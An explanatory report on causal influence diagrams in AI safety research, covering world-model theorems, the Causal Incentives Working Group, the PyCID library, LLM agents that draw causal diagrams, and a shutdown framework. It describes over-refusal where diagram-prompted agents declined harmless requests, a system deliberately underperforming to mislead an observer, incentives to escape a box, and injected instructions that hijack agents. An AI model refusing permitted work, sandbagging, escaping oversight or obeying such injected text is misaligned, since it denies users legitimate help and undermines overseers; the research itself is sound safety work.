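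An agent that pursues only immediate goals does not need a world model. To open a door in the next step, it needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that action is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that one can learn nothing about the transition probabilities from such an agent's policy.

Adapting to new environments requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose each state records both the sprinkler and the grass, and the sprinkler wets the grass within a single time step. An agent can plan perfectly if it knows how likely each action is to lead to each combination of the two. Those probabilities are almost always consistent with a causal arrow in either direction, so the agent need not know whether the sprinkler wets the grass or the wet grass sets off the sprinkler. It would need to know this to adapt if someone broke the sprinkler.

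### Agents that fall short of the assumptions

Real systems rarely meet guarantees that cover every intervention or every goal. A language model may do well on most tasks and fail completely on a few, and even one complete failure makes the 2025 bound useless. The proof needs only a small set of either-or goals, which weakens the assumption somewhat. Richens and colleagues tested agents that violated this assumption in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, but the models recovered from them were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to pursue longer goals.

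Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a version that requires only good average performance and allows agents to act at random. Suppose one bet wins with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. An agent that takes the worse bet 4% of the time loses 3% of its possible successes. One can reverse this calculation and use the agent's losses to limit how often it bets wrongly. The average error of the recovered model is then at most about

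$$\frac{t}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{\bar{\delta}}{c},$$

where $n$ is the number of attempts in each bet, $\bar{\delta}$ is the average regret as a share of the best possible success rate, and $t$ and $c$ depend on how close a bet must be before the proof ignores it. With one reasonable choice, $t$ is 1.73 and $c$ is 0.67. An agent with an average regret of 2% on bets about 10,000 attempts then has an average error of no more than about 0.05. Longer goals shrink only the first term, so the more realistic assumption has a price: the bound never falls below the average regret.

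Other extensions relax the remaining conditions. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites an extension of the 2024 theorem to decisions that affect the environment, which Richens and Everitt had expected to be possible. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the 2025 result to agents that act at random or see only part of their environment. Nayebi also covers agents with a partial view. Two hidden environments can look the same to such an agent under every test, so its behavior can't always reveal the true transition probabilities. Nayebi instead proves that the agent must have a memory that distinguishes between histories with different likely outcomes.

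Some causal questions can't be answered even from a perfect agent's behavior. Suppose pushing and pulling each open a door 70% of the time. An agent can plan perfectly with these figures without knowing whether a pull would have opened the door when a push failed. Nayebi proves that such counterfactuals can't be recovered in general, and notes that the 2024 theorem has the same limit. This weakens Richens and Everitt's suggestion that models recovered from capable agents could support formal definitions of fairness, intention and harm. Counterfactual fairness, for example, depends on what would have happened to the same person, which the recovered model may not determine.

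### Unknown goals and unused models

The researcher in the sprinkler example knew what the robot was trying to do. Suppose that, without her knowing, the robot valued a correct "dry" at 1.5 and a correct "wet" at 1. It would then switch at $q$ = 0.75 instead of 0.625. She would conclude that the sprinkler wets the grass 67% of the time instead of 80%, and this test would not reveal her mistake.

Richens and colleagues explain that, given any two of a policy, a goal and a world model, there is a method for finding the third. Planning finds a policy from a goal and a world model, inverse reinforcement learning finds the goal from a policy and a world model, and their own method finds the world model from a policy and a goal. An observer who has only the policy may be unable to tell an unusual goal from an unusual belief, which limits how much the theorems can help with a system whose goals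 are in doubt. In the 2025 version, the researcher sets the goals, but a system that deliberately did badly on some of them would mislead the researcher in the same way.

The 2025 proof shows that the agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment, but it doesn't show that the agent uses a model when it plans. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem. Whether such a table contains a "world model" depends partly on how one defines the term. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use it for many different things, and that one can view even a policy as having an implicit model.

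Evidence that a system uses its model of the world has to come from inside the system. Richens and Everitt cite a 2022 experiment on a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board in the language model's internal activity. When they altered it, the predictions changed to fit the altered board, even if that position could never occur in a real game. This is much better evidence that the system uses a model of the board than accurate predictions alone.

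The gap matters for the behavioral test of intention, which Ward and colleagues could justify only for agents that are optimal under every intervention and so have no relevant false beliefs. Richens and colleagues offer a variant for agents that may be mistaken. If an agent acts nearly optimally according to its own world model, the same procedure recovers that model, including its errors. But this variant assumes that the agent has a world model, so it can't prove that it has one.

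## Who else took up the diagrams

The people who developed causal influence diagrams also produced most of the definitions and theorems about intention, deception, agency and world models. In April 2025 the website of the Causal Incentives Working Group, which Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt founded, listed 20 papers, and Everitt was an author of 18. The diagrams have also had a few users outside the group. Some used only the graphical notation, while others also adopted the formal model or the incentive concepts.

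### Early users in AI safety

In 2021 Everitt and colleagues were encouraged that several other research groups had adopted causal influence diagrams. Stuart Armstrong and colleagues used them to explain uninfluenceable reward learning and why it is desirable. Koen Holtman used them to develop a framework for making agents indifferent to human intervention, so that the agents gain nothing by causing or preventing it. Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter used them to analyze whether an "unambitious" agent would have an incentive to break out of the box it works in.

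The graphical criteria suit the box problem well, because a missing path from the agent's actions through the outside world to its reward would rule out the incentive. *PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) cites Cohen's and Holtman's papers among those that use the diagrams to predict how incentives will shape an agent's behavior, so both seem to use them for analysis as well as illustration. Armstrong seems to use them mainly for explanation.

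These early users had ties to the group. Hutter had written the reward-tampering paper with Everitt, and Armstrong and Holtman took part in the debate about the redesigned recommender.

In his doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) found that "only a handful" of later works had tried to use incentive concepts in practical experiments. The two he describes, on path-specific objectives and on intention in language models, were both by members of the group. Researchers outside the group had mostly made proposals. Carroll and colleagues, and Ashton and Franklin, suggested using instrumental control incentives to describe and measure manipulation, and Sharkey and colleagues suggested using incentive concepts in safety audits.

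### The cost of a correct graph

Carey attributes the slow uptake mainly to how much someone has to know to draw the graph. To train a recommender to ignore its effect on users' preferences, for example, a designer needs either the agent's own causal model of that effect or a forecast of how the preferences would develop naturally. Most advanced AI systems don't use explicit causal models, and the user data for a forecast may be expensive. The safer system may also perform worse, as the redesigned recommender did.

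One reply is that designers might be able to get the graph from the agent, since Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that adapts well to enough changes must have learned a causal model. Carey thinks this helps only partly, because real systems can't adapt to every change and so don't always have such a model. When they do, the knowledge may be spread over millions of weights, where designers can't easily read or edit it. Even a recovered model might not determine the nested counterfactuals needed to measure how strong an incentive is.

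Another problem is that a designer can extract a causal model only from an agent that already exists, but the safety program was meant to find bad incentives before training. The reply therefore works better for correcting a trained system than for planning a new one.

### Software for solving diagrams

The group made the analysis easier with PyCID, a free Python library. The user lists the arrows and states which nodes are decisions and which are utilities. PyCID then uses the graph alone to find the variables that could have value of information, value of control, a response incentive or an instrumental control incentive. In the recommender example from *Agent Incentives*, it lists users' original and later opinions under value of control, but only their later opinions under instrumental control incentives.

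If the user adds functions and probabilities, PyCID also finds optimal policies, calculates the effects of interventions and solves games. Fox and colleagues give the example of two competing taxis, each of which must stop at either an expensive or a cheap hotel. The second taxi sees where the first has stopped. Guests at the expensive hotel tip better, but two taxis at the same hotel compete for the same guests:

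| First taxi stops at | Second taxi stops at | First taxi's payoff | Second taxi's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive hotel | Expensive hotel | 2 | 2 |
| Expensive hotel | Cheap hotel | 5 | 3 |
| Cheap hotel | Expensive hotel | 3 | 5 |
| Cheap hotel | Cheap hotel | 1 | 1 |

PyCID finds three Nash equilibria in which neither taxi randomizes. In one, the second taxi plans to stop at the expensive hotel whatever happens, so the first goes to the cheap one. This plan is an empty threat, because if the first taxi stopped at the expensive hotel anyway, the second would get 2 by carrying out its plan and 3 by going to the cheap hotel. PyCID can also search for equilibria without empty threats, and it finds only one, in which the first taxi takes the expensive hotel and the second takes the cheap one.

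The 2021 version of PyCID could calculate the value of a piece of information, but it could only check whether the graph allowed response incentives and instrumental control incentives. Fox and colleagues planned to add ways to measure the strength of these incentives and to analyze incentives involving several decisions and several agents. The user also has to supply the graph, so PyCID doesn't reduce the effort that Carey describes.

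The project has a modest following. By August 2025, 109 people had starred it on GitHub, and its code had last changed in September 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software.

### Letting a language model draw the diagram

Researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, found a new use for PyCID. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, have a language model draw a diagram of its own task and consult it while working. None of them appears on the working group's 2023 member list. Their method has three steps:

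1. The model reads the user's instruction and the list of actions it can take, then builds a diagram by adding nodes and arrows. A program checks the diagram for structural faults such as loops and disconnected parts.
2. The diagram, converted to text, goes at the start of the agent's prompt. The agent works out which node matches its current stage of the task, and uses the arrows to consider how it could act more safely and helpfully.
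3. After each action, the model can add or change nodes to reflect what it has just seen.

In one test, a user asked an agent to share their most recent message, which contained a verification code. The agent's diagram had a utility node called "Privacy Violation", and the agent asked for the user's consent before sharing the message. Another agent based on the same model, GPT-4o, had an existing safety prompt but no diagram. It wrote that it shouldn't share sensitive information and then shared the message.

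Hahm and colleagues used three benchmarks. MobileSafetyBench has agents operate a simulated phone, RedCode-Exec gives them harmful code to run or write, and AgentHarm asks them to carry out harmful tasks such as fraud. The results for GPT-4o show how often it refused:

| Benchmark | Existing safety prompt | Diagram drawn once | Diagram updated during the task | Cost per action, drawn once | Cost per action, updated |
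|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileSafetyBench (35 risky tasks) | about 26% | 37.1% | 80.0% | $0.010 | $0.027 |
| RedCode-Exec (4,050 cases) | 30.8% | 46.4% | 46.9% | $0.005 | $0.010 |
| AgentHarm (176 harmful tasks) | about 74% | 85.2% | 86.9% | $0.005 | $0.011 |

Updating the diagram matters most in the phone benchmark, where the danger often appears partway through a task. For example, a user asks the agent to follow Brian's suggestion, and the messages show that Brian is planning a theft. In the other two benchmarks, the danger is usually clear from the start, so a diagram drawn once works nearly as well as an updated one.

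It's less clear how much the causal structure contributes. Updating the diagram makes the model reconsider the risks after every action, which might help even without a graph. The main experiments don't include an agent that keeps a plain list of risks up to date, which would be the natural comparison.

The diagrams also made agents more cautious about harmless tasks. On phone tasks, task completion by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by up to 14% compared with the other prompts, mainly because the agents asked for consent before reading messages. On AgentHarm, agents refused some harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, such as buying distilled water on the dark web. Hahm and colleagues regard these refusals as consistent with safe behavior, though users making such requests might disagree.

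A diagram can help an agent stick to the user's request when it encounters hostile instructions, such as a social media post telling it to transfer money. In ten such tasks, GPT-4o resisted one attack with the safety prompt and seven with a diagram. The number rose from seven to ten for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from zero to one for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and stayed at three for Qwen2.5-72B. The hostile instructions sometimes led Gemini and Qwen to add wrong nodes to their diagrams, so an attacker can corrupt the diagram as well as the agent.

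None of the three steps uses an incentive theorem. The utility nodes describe what the agent ought to care about, such as privacy and legality, rather than the objective it was trained on, so applying the graphical criteria to these diagrams would not reveal the agent's real incentives. The method is closer to the older use of influence diagrams for giving advice, except that the one being advised also draws the diagram.

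On RedCode-Exec, having the smaller GPT-4o-mini draw the diagrams for GPT-4o halved the total cost per action with no loss of safety. But the automatic check detects only structural faults, so a diagram with incorrect causal arrows can pass. Hahm and colleagues acknowledge that a model may lack the knowledge to draw a good diagram in some fields.

### Consumers, savings and memory

Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, adapted the formal model for economics. They want to simulate how policies affect the digital economy, where people, firms and AI systems exchange data. Their paper came only partly from outside the working group, because Sebastian Benthall was on the group's 2023 member list and co-wrote *Incentives from a causal perspective* on its behalf with Everitt, Fox and colleagues. His co-author on the 2026 paper, Alan Lujan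 of Johns Hopkins University, was not on the list.

They keep the SCIM's division into decisions, utilities and other variables, as well as its causal arrows and information links. They then make several changes:

- **Constraints.** Earlier variables can limit a decision. For example, consumers can't spend more than they have.
- **Open inputs.** Unlike a SCIM, the new model can leave some starting variables without a function or probability distribution, so that another model can supply their values.
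- **Repetition.** The values at the end of one period can fill the open inputs of the next. A discount variable sets how much the future counts, and it can change over time.

Open inputs let a modeler build a large model from smaller ones, and sometimes solve the parts separately. Suppose a consumer decides how much to spend this year and next, and only savings connect the two years. The modeler can find the best plan for next year at each possible level of savings, then use those answers to plan this year. With 1,000 possible spending rules for each year and 50 levels of savings, this takes 50 × 1,000 + 1,000 = 51,000 checks, while searching both years jointly takes 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000.

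This shortcut is safe if the connecting variables are d-separated from next year's utility, given next year's decisions and what the consumer knows when making them. With habits, spending now affects later satisfaction directly as well as through savings, because someone who lived well this year may enjoy an ordinary meal less next year. The connecting variables must then include past spending, and the modeler has to solve next year's problem for every combination of savings and past spending.

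The new model can also represent an agent that forgets. Researchers usually model an agent with a limited view of its surroundings as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), and the usual way to solve one assumes that the agent combines everything it has seen into the best possible beliefs. In Benthall and Lujan's model, an agent remembers only what the graph allows. In one example, it chooses how much random error $r$ to accept in its memory and incurs a penalty of $1/r$, much as a firm pays to store data. Benthall and Lujan argue that a POMDP can't represent this choice, because it doesn't treat memory as something the agent decides about.

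They cite the work on reward tampering, deception and manipulation as background, but don't apply its incentive criteria. They solve models in parts using a result from Koller and Milch's 2003 work on games. So far their model covers only one agent, and they leave models with several agents and faster algorithms to future work.

### What became of the working group

Carey traces the project to conversations with Everitt at FHI in 2019 about whether Pearl's causal models could help with AI safety. When the group formed in late 2020, its other members came from Oxford and the University of Toronto, according to FHI. By July 2023, when Carey and colleagues gave a tutorial on its work, the group had 13 members at seven institutions, including New York University and the University of Barcelona.

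In his thesis, Carey advised future researchers to start from a safety problem and use incentive concepts where they help, instead of developing concepts and then looking for applications. His model for this is a 2023 paper that he wrote with Everitt about shutting down an AI system. Let $H = 0$ mean that a human overseer orders a shutdown, $S = 0$ that the system shuts down, and $U$ the benefit to the human. They identify three conditions:

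- **Obedience:** the system shuts down whenever the overseer orders it to, so $S_{H=0} = 0$.
- **Vigilance:** the overseer orders a shutdown whenever, given what they know, $\mathbb{E}[U]$ is lower than $\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}]$.
- **Caution:** shutting down does no harm on average, so $\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}] \geq 0$.

Together these conditions guarantee that $\mathbb{E}[U] \geq 0$. Whenever a shutdown would be better for the human, a vigilant overseer orders one and an obedient system complies, so the human never does worse on average than with a shutdown. Caution ensures that the shutdown itself is not harmful, as it might be if, for example, the system had left copies of itself running.

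Vigilance is the hardest condition to meet, because the overseer must recognize when the system is about to do harm. Carey leaves open how to give a system an incentive to provide the necessary information. The result uses the SCIM and its potential responses, but not a graphical criterion.

The group still existed in some form in late 2025. In April, its website had an invitation for new people to join its meetings, and in November, Everitt's profile on the social network Bluesky described him as its leader (Everitt 2025). The website's list of papers stopped in 2024, but members kept publishing together. ML Anthology's *Richens, Jonathan* page lists two 2025 papers by Richens and Everitt, one on world models and one on the limits of predicting agents from their behavior. The diagrams had become more of an occasional tool. In January 2025, around the time MONA appeared, Everitt praised a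 paper on supervising an AI system's process, adding that it came "with pretty CIDs to illustrate".
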